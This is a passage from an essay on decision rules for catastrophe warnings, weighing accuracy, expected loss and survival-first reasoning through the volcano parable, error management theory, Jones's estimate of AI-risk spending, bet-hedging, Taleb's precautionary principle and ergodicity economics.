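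Defenders of blanket dismissal can accept the usual objection, that anyone who follows it will never detect a real catastrophe, because most people are not employed to detect catastrophes. Nobody judges a baker by her tornado forecasts, for example. If every baker in a town studied weather maps, they would raise more false alarms and have less time to bake.

But the baker is safe only if somebody else is watching the sky and she takes shelter when the siren sounds. Under blanket dismissal, she would ignore sirens as well as rumors. If she takes shelter, she is ignoring most warnings but deferring to a few people whose job is to give them. For AI, those people would presumably include Hubinger, whose estimate Mueller wants to dismiss.

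## The case for judging the rule by expected loss

The baker can ignore the weather maps because other people are watching the weather. But those people can follow the rule too, and it may be decades before anyone notices. Scott Alexander defended ignoring Velikovsky, but he is much more critical of people who dismiss warnings when their job is to check them. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes a security guard at a pillow store that nobody wants to rob. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it.

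The guard is almost always right, but he is useless to the store. People who judge rules by expected loss think only his usefulness counts. To them, a rule that is right 99.9% of the time may be excellent or disastrous, depending on what happens the other 0.1% of the time.

### A volcano that erupts once in a thousand years

Alexander's longest example is set on an island whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting in any given year. A few faint signs precede an eruption, such as a slight change in the color of the lava, and the queen founds a learned society to read them. Some members honestly try, but the others belong to a secret cult that consults a rock inscribed "the volcano is not erupting". Every so often, an honest member tells the queen that the lava looks odd. When nothing happens, she punishes the member for the false alarm and promotes the cultists, who were confident and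 right. After five hundred years, all her successor's advisers are cultists. The lava changes, the sulfur smells different and the earth shakes. The advisers check the rock each time, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

The chance of 500 years without an eruption is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so a cult that always says no will more likely than not have a perfect record.

Honest volcanologists can disappear much faster than that. Suppose each of them warns of nine eruptions in ten and raises a false alarm once in 50 quiet years. Over a quiet 30-year career, an honest volcanologist has a 55% chance of never raising a false alarm, while a cultist is certain not to raise one. If the queen starts with equal numbers of each, keeps only people with clean records and lets them train their replacements, cultists make up 65% of the society after one generation and 95% after five.

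She has chosen well if accuracy is the standard, since the cultists are right in 99.9% of years and the honest volcanologists in 98%. The comparison changes when each error is weighted by the loss it causes. Let C be the loss from an evacuation and L the loss from an eruption without one. Following the cult gives an expected loss of 0.001L a year. Following an honest volcanologist gives about 0.021C for evacuations, plus 0.0001L for missed eruptions. The honest advice has the lower expected loss whenever L/C is above about 23. At a ratio of 1,000, which seems low when an evacuation means a few days in boats and an eruption without one kills everybody, the expected loss from following the cult is about eight times as high.

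This arithmetic assumes that the honest members can predict eruptions from the lava's color. If they could not, the queen would be right to fire them and, at a loss ratio above 1,000, to move the kingdom to another island.

Alexander suggests that experts adopt the rule out of laziness, and also embarrassment, because it is more humiliating to get something wrong that a rock would have got right than to miss an event nobody else foresaw. False alarms also show up during an expert's career, while most misses don't. Even a miss may not stop people from favoring experts who dismiss warnings. Alexander also describes a port weatherman who never predicts hurricanes, and the merchants love him because he never tells them to cancel a voyage. When a hurricane kills many people, he calls it an outlier, and an investigation clears him.

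These are parables, so they aren't evidence of how often real institutions behave like the queen. The US weather officials who banned the word "tornado" from forecasts came fairly close to behaving like her.

### What the experts' agreement is worth

The cult also harms people who ask it for advice. An islander who knows only the base rate should be 99.9% sure that there will be no eruption this year. If she then consults several experts, and all say they have studied the matter and there will be none, she might reasonably become 99.999% sure. But Alexander points out that if the experts were only repeating the rule, she should have stayed at 99.9%.

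Her odds against an eruption have gone from about 1,000 to 1 to about 100,000 to 1. A change that large requires evidence that is 100 times as probable in a quiet year as in an eruption year. Two honest volcanologists of the kind described above could supply nearly all of that evidence if they read the signs independently, because an all-clear from each is 9.8 times as probable in a quiet year. A thousand cultists could supply no such evidence, because they would have said the same thing in either case.

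This false confidence affects what she does. At a probability of 0.1%, precautions are worth taking for anyone with a loss ratio above 1,000, and at 0.001% only for those above 100,000. Islanders between those figures would give up precautions that they ought to keep. A baker who privately dismisses every warning misleads nobody, whereas an expert who does so in secret makes other people's estimates worse. (The same goes for alarm. If ten experts issue a warning because they all read the same alarming book, their agreement is worth about as much as the book.)

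### Snakes, sticks and smoke detectors

The queen picks her advisers by counting their errors. Natural selection also favors some ways of judging over others, but an animal's errors matter only through their effect on its survival and reproduction. *Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) argues that if one kind of error has done more harm than another over many generations, selection should favor a bias toward the less harmful error, even when that bias makes errors more frequent overall.

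Haselton and Buss applied the theory to courtship. They argued that a missed sexual opportunity was worse for an ancestral man than a rebuff, so men should overestimate women's interest. Trusting a man who then left could do an ancestral woman great harm, so women should underestimate men's commitment. In a study of 217 students, women rated men's tendency to avoid commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.96. This is weak support, because men's opinions of other men are a poor measure of the truth, and Haselton and Buss acknowledge that their questions may have been leading. The prediction about women is still useful here because it shows that the theory favors dismissing a class of claims when wrongly believing them is the worse mistake. The theory therefore gives no general reason to heed warnings.

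For physical danger, a miss is usually more harmful than a false alarm. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the criterion formula from signal detection theory to an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass, measuring harm as lost biological fitness. There are nine sticks for every snake, and jumping away needlessly does 1 unit of harm. If a bite does no more harm than a jump, the animal should demand strong evidence of a snake before it moves. If a bite does 50 units of harm, the animal should jump even at evidence more than five times as probable from a stick as from a snake. Since sticks are also nine times as common, this means jumping at an object that is about 50 times as likely to be a stick. Nearly all the animal's jumps will be false alarms, but no other policy has a lower expected loss.

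The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. People put up with a detector that goes off over burnt toast because a less sensitive one might stay silent during a fire. Nesse thinks anxiety and coughing work the same way. Experiments provide some evidence of such biases in perception. Haselton and Nettle describe work by John Neuhoff, who moved loudspeakers on cables and found that listeners judged sounds of rising intensity to be closer and moving faster than matching sounds of falling intensity.

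The expected-loss arithmetic applies to warnings of catastrophe as it does to any danger, but the biological argument doesn't, because selection can shape a response only to dangers that recur. Snakes bit people in every generation, but nobody descends from a long line of people who lived through extinctions, so our instincts about such warnings have no record of success. The animal in the grass is also harmed when it misses a danger, whereas nearly all the cultists who dismissed the volcano died of other causes.

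### Acting on a warning one thinks is false

Haselton and Nettle say that by adopting a belief they mean "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, an animal that jumps away from a possible snake would believe that it has seen one. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that this confuses biased behavior with biased belief. A person can make one kind of error far more often than the other without holding any biased beliefs.

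Their example is the actor George Clooney. Suppose that 2% of women would welcome his advances, that he knows this, and that a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that a 1% chance is enough to justify an approach. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will slap him. His estimate is correct, but an observer might conclude from the slaps that he overestimates his appeal.

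The probability needed to justify acting on a warning is 50% when wrongly dismissing it would do as much harm as wrongly acting on it. It falls to 9% when wrongly dismissing it would do ten times as much harm, and by only another eight percentage points when the ratio rises to a hundred. A moderate difference in harm is therefore enough to justify acting on a warning that is probably false, even if the potential loss is not astronomical.

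Much of the appeal of blanket dismissal comes from treating the belief that warnings are false and the decision not to prepare as one thing. The rule's excellent record supports only the belief, so someone can agree with Mueller about nearly all prophecies of doom and still pay for a storm cellar.

People who want others to heed a warning can make the opposite mistake of exaggerating the risk. McKay and Efferson point out that someone in the path of an approaching object does best to estimate its arrival accurately and then step aside early. Believing that it will arrive sooner than it will is second best, and useful only if something prevents accurate belief. By the same reasoning, a campaigner who presents a 2% risk as nearly certain may persuade people to take the right precaution, but will mislead anyone who uses the figure for another decision.

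McKay and Efferson also give an example of blanket dismissal, in which an airport security guard notices a style of clothing worn by 99% of terrorists and 20% of other passengers. If he searches everyone dressed that way, he will search about 200,000 innocent people per million passengers. If he allows for how rare terrorists are and searches only people who are more likely than not to be terrorists, he will search nobody. The second rule produces far fewer errors, but McKay and Efferson call it "completely worthless". Neither rule accounts for the losses from a search or an attack, so he can't use either to decide whether the searches are worth making.

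### Who sets the standard of proof

Philosophers of science had already debated a version of this problem, which they called inductive risk: the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If Rudner is right, a volcanologist likewise needs stronger evidence to announce "no eruption" when more people live near the volcano.

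Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do, because one hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes. This suits the tornado case, since two farmers with different loss ratios can use the same 28% probability. Rudner had anticipated the reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 28% already accepts the hypothesis that 28% is correct.

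Isaac Levi took a third position in 1960. He argued that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting one as true differs from acting on it for a practical purpose, and that the aims of inquiry alone can set the standards for acceptance. On his account, a scientist may sincerely believe that the volcano will not erupt and still board the boat.

Jeffrey's division of labor seems the best of the three when listeners can use a probability. It fails when they need a siren, because a siren can only be on or off. Whoever controls the siren has to choose a threshold for everyone, and Rudner's argument is hard to avoid in that case.

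### Simple rules with costs built in

Ecological rationality, which judges a rule by its fit to an environment, is compatible with judging rules by expected loss. Its supporters defend some crude rules, but they have already built the losses from errors into the rules they study. Luan and colleagues illustrate this with a fast-and-frugal tree for emergency patients with severe chest pain. The doctor first checks the heart tracing for a particular change and, if it is there, sends the patient to coronary care. Otherwise the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint, and if it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. The remaining patients go to coronary care if they have any of five other danger signs.

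The exits, meaning the answers that end the questioning, set the tree's criterion. One bad sign is enough to send a patient to coronary care if both early exits lead there, but all three signs must be bad if both early exits lead to an ordinary bed. Luan and colleagues proved that when two trees ask the same questions in the same order, the first exit at which they differ determines which one raises the alarm more readily, regardless of later exits. A doctor who worries more about misses can therefore change one early exit without using a formula.

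They then scored the four possible three-question trees by payoff across 6,006 combinations of cue quality, bias and overlap. A correct verdict always earned 10 points. When a miss lost 50 points and a false alarm lost 10, the tree that raised the alarm at any bad sign scored highest. When both errors lost 10, the two intermediate trees did better. When a false alarm lost 50, the tree that raised the alarm at any bad sign scored far below the other three.

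Another comparison tested the trees against more elaborate methods that had to learn from past cases. When asking questions added nothing to the loss, the statistically ideal method did worse than the best-suited trees until it had about 200 cases to learn from. When each question added to the loss, even a method designed to ask few questions needed roughly 800 cases to catch up, or 1,500 if misses counted as the worse error. A simple majority vote among the cues did about as well when questions added nothing to the loss and both errors counted equally, but it did worse when misses counted more, because its criterion is fixed.

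Dismissing every warning would have lost 20 points per case in the condition with a heavy penalty for misses and broken even in the other two. But Luan and colleagues made emergencies and false alarms equally common. If only one case in a thousand were a real emergency, dismissing everything would earn 9.94 points per case out of a possible 10, even if each miss lost 50 points. The rule can therefore score well when emergencies are rare and a miss loses only five times as many points as a false alarm.

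I doubt that members of this school really disagree about whether to judge a rule by accuracy or expected loss. They report accuracy when the two errors are about equally bad and, as Luan and colleagues say openly, treat it as secondary when they aren't. They do disagree with signal detection theorists about how much a person must know to choose a good rule. Setting the optimal criterion requires exact payoffs and probabilities, while choosing a tree requires only a rough idea of which error is worse. Someone who says that blanket dismissal fits its environment must at least give a rough idea of which error is worse there.

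### What Jones's calculation assumes

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to quantify the whole problem for AI, starting from the coronavirus pandemic. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much of its income a society should spend each year to make it safer. His main case assumes a single 1% chance of extinction, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and removing half of the removable part would take a full year's GDP. He values a life at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley defend leaving future generations out of the argument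 because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes.

On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, but rises to 29.5% if the calculation includes one future generation. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

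The main result is inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 15.8% of that each year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 to someone who values a life at $10 million, and removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000. The units seem to be mismatched. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the formula counts ten years of sacrifice as one.

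Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten. The 15.8% figure is then right for somebody who puts the initial risk at 10%, as Hubinger does, and the 8.3% figure for somebody who puts it at 5%, the typical answer in the 2022 survey of researchers. If the initial risk is below roughly 2.4%, the best amount to spend is nothing. So the method still supports very large spending for people who accept the experts' figures, but no longer for those who accept only the 1% that Jones called conservative.

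That cutoff depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. The earlier calculation with Mueller and Stewart's formula broke even at 0.07% per decade because of the assumption that $75 billion a year would halve the risk. Jones assumes that about $29 trillion would remove a quarter of it. Nobody has measured the actual effect, which may well lie between the two.

The size of the loss is also open to argument. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts the main conclusion but considers what governments pay to prevent another kind of extinction. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on deflecting asteroids, and she estimates that this cut the risk of a strike that would wipe out its population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This implies that the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of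 the comparable figure in Jones's model. At that value, even the uncorrected formula gives no reason to spend anything in the main case.

Chevalier considers two explanations for the low spending. People may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may just find small probabilities hard to judge. A third explanation is that each country has a reason to let others pay. I find the last two easier to believe, since only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defense by NASA in a 2023 poll that she cites. If so, the low spending reflects politics and doesn't show that the lives are worth less.

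### When nobody knows the probability

The result of Jones's calculation now depends on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%, and many people think nobody can know that. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that no one at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea what would follow, and that no one can foresee the results of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He also distrusts the arguments themselves. He thinks destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

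Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks us to imagine a starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would know nothing about its crew's intentions, but few of us would conclude that we were safe.

Cowen may mean that things very rarely kill off humanity, so we should assume that AI won't. But the rate depends on which cases one counts. It is near zero if one counts major inventions since farming, none of which has wiped us out, and near 100% if one counts the more intelligent species in our own ancestry, which Alexander says wiped out their predecessors every time.

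Nor does extinction have a chance of about 1% just because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, if that is the argument. The estimate would then fall whenever someone thought of another thing that the starship's crew might want. Alexander also rejects treating an unproven danger as zero. He recalls that early in 2020 doctors said there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had studied the question.

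His own suggestion is less convincing. He says that when we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. But "the crew will kill us" gets 50% only if the possibilities are killing us and not killing us. If they are killing us, enslaving us and doing neither, it gets a third. He has just made the same objection to counting scenarios. Ignorance alone doesn't give us a probability of 1%, 50% or any other figure.

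Someone who judges by expected loss needs to know only which side of a threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. Alexander asks whether Cowen's "distant possibility" means 33%, 5 to 10%, or 1%. In the corrected version of Jones's calculation, the threshold is 2.4%, so the answer decides whether to spend a great deal or nothing. An agnostic who favors spending nothing must be confident that the risk is below 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with being agnostic about it.

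Economists also have a standard way of representing people who dislike unknown probabilities. In his conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari suggests applying it to Jones's problem. The method judges each policy by the worst of the probabilities that seem possible. If they range from 0.1% to 10%, doing nothing is judged as if the probability of catastrophe were 10%, so uncertainty about the probability becomes a reason for more protection. The method is very cautious, though, and a person who applied it to every warning might do little except take precautions. Lashkari also doubts the surveys of AI researchers, whose answers may depend on how the questions were framed.

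Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander's reply leaves out. He writes that the calm of recent decades rested on American dominance and slow technological change, and that it is ending whatever we decide about AI. In his view, a country that held back would still face war and upheaval, possibly with China in the lead, and would lose whatever help AI could give against other dangers. He added in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. Any estimate of expected loss should include these possible harms of heeding the warning. If stopping AI raised other extinction risks by as much as it lowered the risk from AI, it would not be worth doing, however likely an AI catastrophe was.

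But to use this argument Cowen has to estimate how those risks compare, and he does predict that the good from AI will "considerably outweigh the bad". He can't also hold that nobody can make such predictions. His argument is also directed against halting AI. He supports research on making AI safe and has paid for some, which is closer to the kind of spending Jones had in mind. But Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops, so some of the harms that worry Cowen should be in Jones's calculation as well.

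## The case for putting survival before average results

Jones counts the extinction of humanity and ten years of lower consumption in one sum, then looks for the policy with the best total. Some writers object to adding them up at all. They argue that when ignoring one correct warning would be fatal, an average over every outcome is a poor guide for someone who will live through only one of them. On this view, a rule about warnings should put the survival of those who follow it first.

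### A game with a good average

Suppose a player stakes everything she owns on each round of a game. Each round multiplies her wealth by 1.05 with probability 99% and destroys it with probability 1%. On average a round multiplies wealth by 0.99 × 1.05, or 1.0395, so after 100 rounds her expected wealth is about 48 times what she started with. But her chance of surviving that long is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The survivors have about 131 times their starting wealth, and everybody else has nothing. After 69 rounds just over half of all players have nothing, yet expected wealth keeps rising because the survivors' fortunes grow faster than their number shrinks.

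Now suppose someone warns her before each round that this round will ruin her. One warning in 100 is true. Heeding a warning costs 2% of her wealth and removes the danger, which leaves a certain gain of 3%.

| After 100 rounds | Dismissing every warning | Heeding every warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per warning | 99% | 1% |
| Expected wealth (start = 1) | 48 | 19 |
| Median wealth | 0 | 19 |
| Chance of survival | 37% | 100% |

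The loss ratio is 1.05/0.02, or 52.5, so the action threshold is about 1.9%, and no warning gives a probability that high. Dismissing the warnings is therefore more accurate and has a lower expected loss, yet most people who do this lose everything. Finley's tornado table could not show this problem because a district struck by a tornado was still there for the next forecast.

A player who may hold back some wealth has another way to avoid ruin. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces it to J. L. Kelly, who noticed in 1956 that a gambler who maximizes expected wealth at the races will bet everything on one horse and lose it all the first time that horse is beaten. Kelly proposed maximizing the long-run growth rate instead. In the game above, without the warnings, that means staking 79% of one's wealth each round and keeping the other 21%. A bad round then causes a painful loss but doesn't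 ruin the player, and in the long run wealth grows by about 2.3% a round.

### Seeds in the desert

Plant and animal populations also grow by multiplication from one generation to the next. According to *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, the fitness of a lineage over many generations depends on the geometric mean of its growth factors, not their ordinary average. The geometric mean of ten factors is the tenth root of their product, so if one factor is zero, the mean is zero, however large the others are.

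Suppose each seed of a desert plant leaves three new seeds if it sprouts in a good year and none if it sprouts in a drought, and one year in ten is a drought. If every seed sprouts, the average growth factor is 2.7, but the first drought ends the lineage. If a fifth of the seeds stay dormant, and dormant seeds keep perfectly, the factor is 2.6 in a good year and 0.2 in a drought. The average falls to 2.36, but the geometric mean rises from zero to about 2, so the plants roughly double per year on average over the long run. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* reports that real desert annuals keep some seeds dormant even in favorable conditions.

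Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average in exchange for a higher geometric mean. Not all caution is bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* points out that if playing safe is already best for the individual on average, bet-hedging isn't needed to explain it. This is true of the animal that jumps away from sticks, the standard example in error management theory.

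Populations with the same geometric mean growth factor can have different chances of survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals and had good and bad generations at random. Three of them had the same geometric mean, about 0.775, so all three were heading for extinction. In the steadiest, the growth factor was either 0.8 or 0.75. In the most variable, it was either 0.5 or 1.2, and after about 15 generations this population was the most likely to be alive. A run of good generations could postpone its extinction, whereas the steadiest population shrank even in good generations.

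Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues make a similar point in *The evolution of error* about starving animals, which may do best to take whatever risk gives them a chance of surviving. So putting survival first doesn't always mean avoiding risk. People who will probably die anyway may be right to ignore warnings about a dangerous remedy.

### When everybody shares one fate

A rule can "fit" its environment in the sense that the people who follow it survive. Whether blanket dismissal fits in this sense depends on whether disasters strike people separately or all at once, which neither accuracy nor expected loss measures.

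Suppose that in two countries every farmer dismisses every warning, each farm has a 1% chance of ruin each round, and farms that survive grow by 5%. In the first country the danger is tornadoes, which destroy about one farm in a hundred each round, and the neighbors take over the empty land. Farming as a whole grows by nearly 4% a round, which matches the expected average. In the second country the danger is a volcano that destroys either every farm or none, so there is a 63% chance that no farms are left after 100 rounds. Dismissing every warning suits the first country but will eventually destroy all farming in the second, even though each farmer's accuracy, risk and expected loss are the same in both.

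Quiet years favor people who dismiss warnings, as on the queen's island. If farmers who heed warnings start with half the land in the second country and grow by 3% a round, their share falls to 13% after 100 rounds without an eruption.

The biological remedy is to keep one event from hitting every member of a population. Okabe and colleagues note that a population survives much better when its members disperse to places with different histories. They also revisit a model with two habitats, one rich but prone to occasional catastrophes and the other safe but so poor that a population living only there would shrink by 2% a generation. The geometric mean is highest when parents put 80 to 85% of their offspring in the rich habitat and the rest in the poor one, so the poor habitat is worth using even though it can't sustain a population by itself.

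A minority who heed warnings could play the same role in a society of dismissers, and this is a better defense of them than their record of predictions. But it works only if their precautions would save them when everyone else dies, as a storm cellar can save a family. If a catastrophe would reach the people in the cellars too, a society can't hedge by letting its members differ, and its survival depends on what it does as a whole.

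### Taleb's line between harm and ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, has turned this into a principle for public policy. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the general public, and scientists are not nearly certain it is safe, the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead.

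They limit the principle to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. To decide whether it applies, they ask whether the harm would stay local and whether its distribution has "fat tails", so that a single event can outweigh all the others combined. An accident at one nuclear plant may be terrible, but it is local, so they would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They want severe restrictions on genetically modified crops because these can crossbreed with wild plants and spread without limit. They exclude the Loch Ness monster, which critics had suggested the principle would oblige us to fear, because it could harm only people at Loch Ness.

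A follower of Taleb can still ignore most warnings but, unlike someone who dismisses them all, has to ask first whether the harm could spread everywhere and be permanent.

The main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. An action with a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable if taken once. After 10,000 such actions the chance of survival is about 37%, and after 50,000 it is below 1%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

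That conclusion is too strong. Ruin becomes certain if the risk stays the same each time, but the risk can fall. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving an endless series of exposures is about 98%. Long-term survival requires the risk to keep falling fast enough, and a society can sometimes bring this about by taking a risk now, such as testing a new vaccine.

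People who distrust climate models often take this as a reason to ignore warnings based on them. Taleb and colleagues argue that skeptics should be more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and an unexpectedly good outcome can't compensate for ruin. They assume that distrust only widens the range of possible outcomes. Someone who thinks the models tend to overstate the danger will also shift that range toward milder outcomes, and may reasonably end up less worried.

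### Averages over time and over possible worlds

The physicist Ole Peters objects to expected values on more general grounds. His standard example is a repeated coin toss in which heads increases a player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The expected gain is 5% a toss, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so over time a player loses about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is 131 times the starting amount, but the typical player has about half a percent of the original money left, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

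Peters argues that an expected value is an average over possible worlds, but a person lives in only one of them and experiences the average over time. Mathematicians call a process ergodic when the two averages are equal. When they differ, Peters thinks individuals should maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, an approach he calls ergodicity economics.

A person who repeatedly faces a 5% chance of losing 95% of her wealth has an expected loss of 4.75% a round. Without insurance, however, her wealth shrinks by about 14% a round in the long run, so by Peters's standard she should pay up to about 14% of it each round for full insurance. Peters simulated five people facing this risk who insured one another whenever doing so raised their growth rates. They ended up far richer than five others who went by expected wealth and never bought insurance.

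Economists were not persuaded, because expected utility theory, their usual account of choice under risk, already treats losing everything as more than twice as bad as losing half. It averages the subjective value of the outcomes, called utility, instead of the amounts of money. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that an average can be a sensible basis for a choice even if nobody lives through it, because every decision under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that won't happen.

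They also give an example in which maximizing growth leads to a terrible choice. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 every round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance each time of wiping out practically everything, so she has a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million. If the wipeout is severe enough, the first process has the higher average growth rate, so by Peters's standard she should choose it, even though it is certain to leave her with almost nothing.

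Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, relates growth theory to expected utility theory by comparing how much an investor should put into shares under each. Let μ be the expected return on shares, r the return on a safe account and σ the volatility of shares. To maximize growth, an investor puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of her wealth into shares. Expected utility theory gives the same fraction divided by γ, a measure of how much she dislikes risk. The two agree when γ is 1, which corresponds to valuing wealth by its logarithm. An investor with a γ of 3 would buy a third as many shares, a choice that growth theory doesn't account for.

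Peters himself had pointed out the link to the logarithm in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) extend the link to other utility functions, each of which maximizes growth when wealth changes in a particular way. They conclude that how much risk a person takes should depend more on her circumstances than on her temperament. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, see only an old theory with "a new metaphysical justification".

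The critics are right that expected utility can account for ruin. But it does so only if someone chooses a utility function that makes ruin bad enough, as the game with the warnings shows.

| How the player values wealth | Most she would pay per round to remove the 1% risk |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 1.05% of her wealth |
| By its square root | 2.1% |
| By its logarithm | Anything short of everything |

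When precautions cost 2%, the first player dismisses every warning and the other two heed every one. Expected utility theory permits all three attitudes. Peters's complaint is therefore a weak objection to the theory but a strong one to the common practice of adding up dollars as if the same person or society could always absorb the next loss. The cost-loss rule for tornadoes and Mueller and Stewart's formula for terrorism both do this. That is reasonable for a government that faces many separate losses, each small relative to its budget, but much less so when the government would not survive the loss.

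### Keeping the choice open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a more moderate view in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For catastrophes, he separately proposes that regulators take special precautions against the worst case.

The idea of giving something up to keep an option open came from economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs justifies more caution when the damage is irreversible. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result that year.

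Suppose a dam would bring a profit of 100 but permanently flood a valley. There is a 30% chance that the valley contains something worth 250, such as a plant with medical uses, and a survey will settle the matter within a year. Building now has an expected value of 100 − 0.3 × 250 = 25, so it seems worth doing. But if waiting a year only reduces the profit to 90, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 = 63, because the dam would be built only if the survey found nothing valuable. The option to decide later is therefore worth 38.

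This is still an expected-value argument, so a person can accept it without putting survival first. It depends on the survey, because if the year produced no new information, waiting would be worth only 15 and it would be better to build at once. Someone who dismisses every warning unexamined chooses to be in that position, since she will not read the survey.

Delay can remove options. Sunstein notes that some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country that waits for certainty before cutting emissions is giving up choices. But a precaution can also be hard to undo. The money spent on a sea wall can't be recovered if the wall turns out to be unnecessary, which is a reason to begin with cheap, reversible measures.

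### Permanent, enormous and unlimited losses

People arguing about catastrophe often treat irreversible, very large and unbounded losses as the same thing. An irreversible loss is one that nobody can undo, and an unbounded loss is one with no limit to how bad it could be.

Irreversibility alone does not make a loss serious. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that because time runs in one direction, every loss is irreversible in a sense. The extinction of a beetle found on a single hillside is permanent, but most people would not pay much to prevent it. A depression may be over in ten years and still cost trillions of dollars.

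A permanent loss doesn't have to be infinite either. Losing $100 a year forever is equivalent to losing $2,000 today if the interest rate is 5%. Death is permanent, but people risk it by crossing busy roads to buy milk, so they evidently don't treat it as infinitely bad.

Taleb and colleagues argue that ruin is infinitely harmful because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. This fits badly with their other argument, that a constant risk of ruin makes ruin certain in the end. If so, humanity's future has a finite expected length whatever we do today. With a background risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, we would lose about 1,000 expected years by going extinct now. That loss is enormous, but it is infinite only under a further assumption, such as that the background risk falls quickly enough for us to have a chance of lasting forever.

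Most of the case for putting survival first doesn't require unlimited losses; only the claim that cost-benefit analysis breaks down altogether does. The player in the game goes broke because her losses are permanent and she stakes everything each time. The value of waiting to build the dam depends on the decision being irreversible and on the chance of learning more. Loss ratios can account for damage that is very large but finite.

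### How much risk of ruin to allow

Every policy carries some risk of ruin, so a rule that permits no such risk would rule out every policy. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both create risks.

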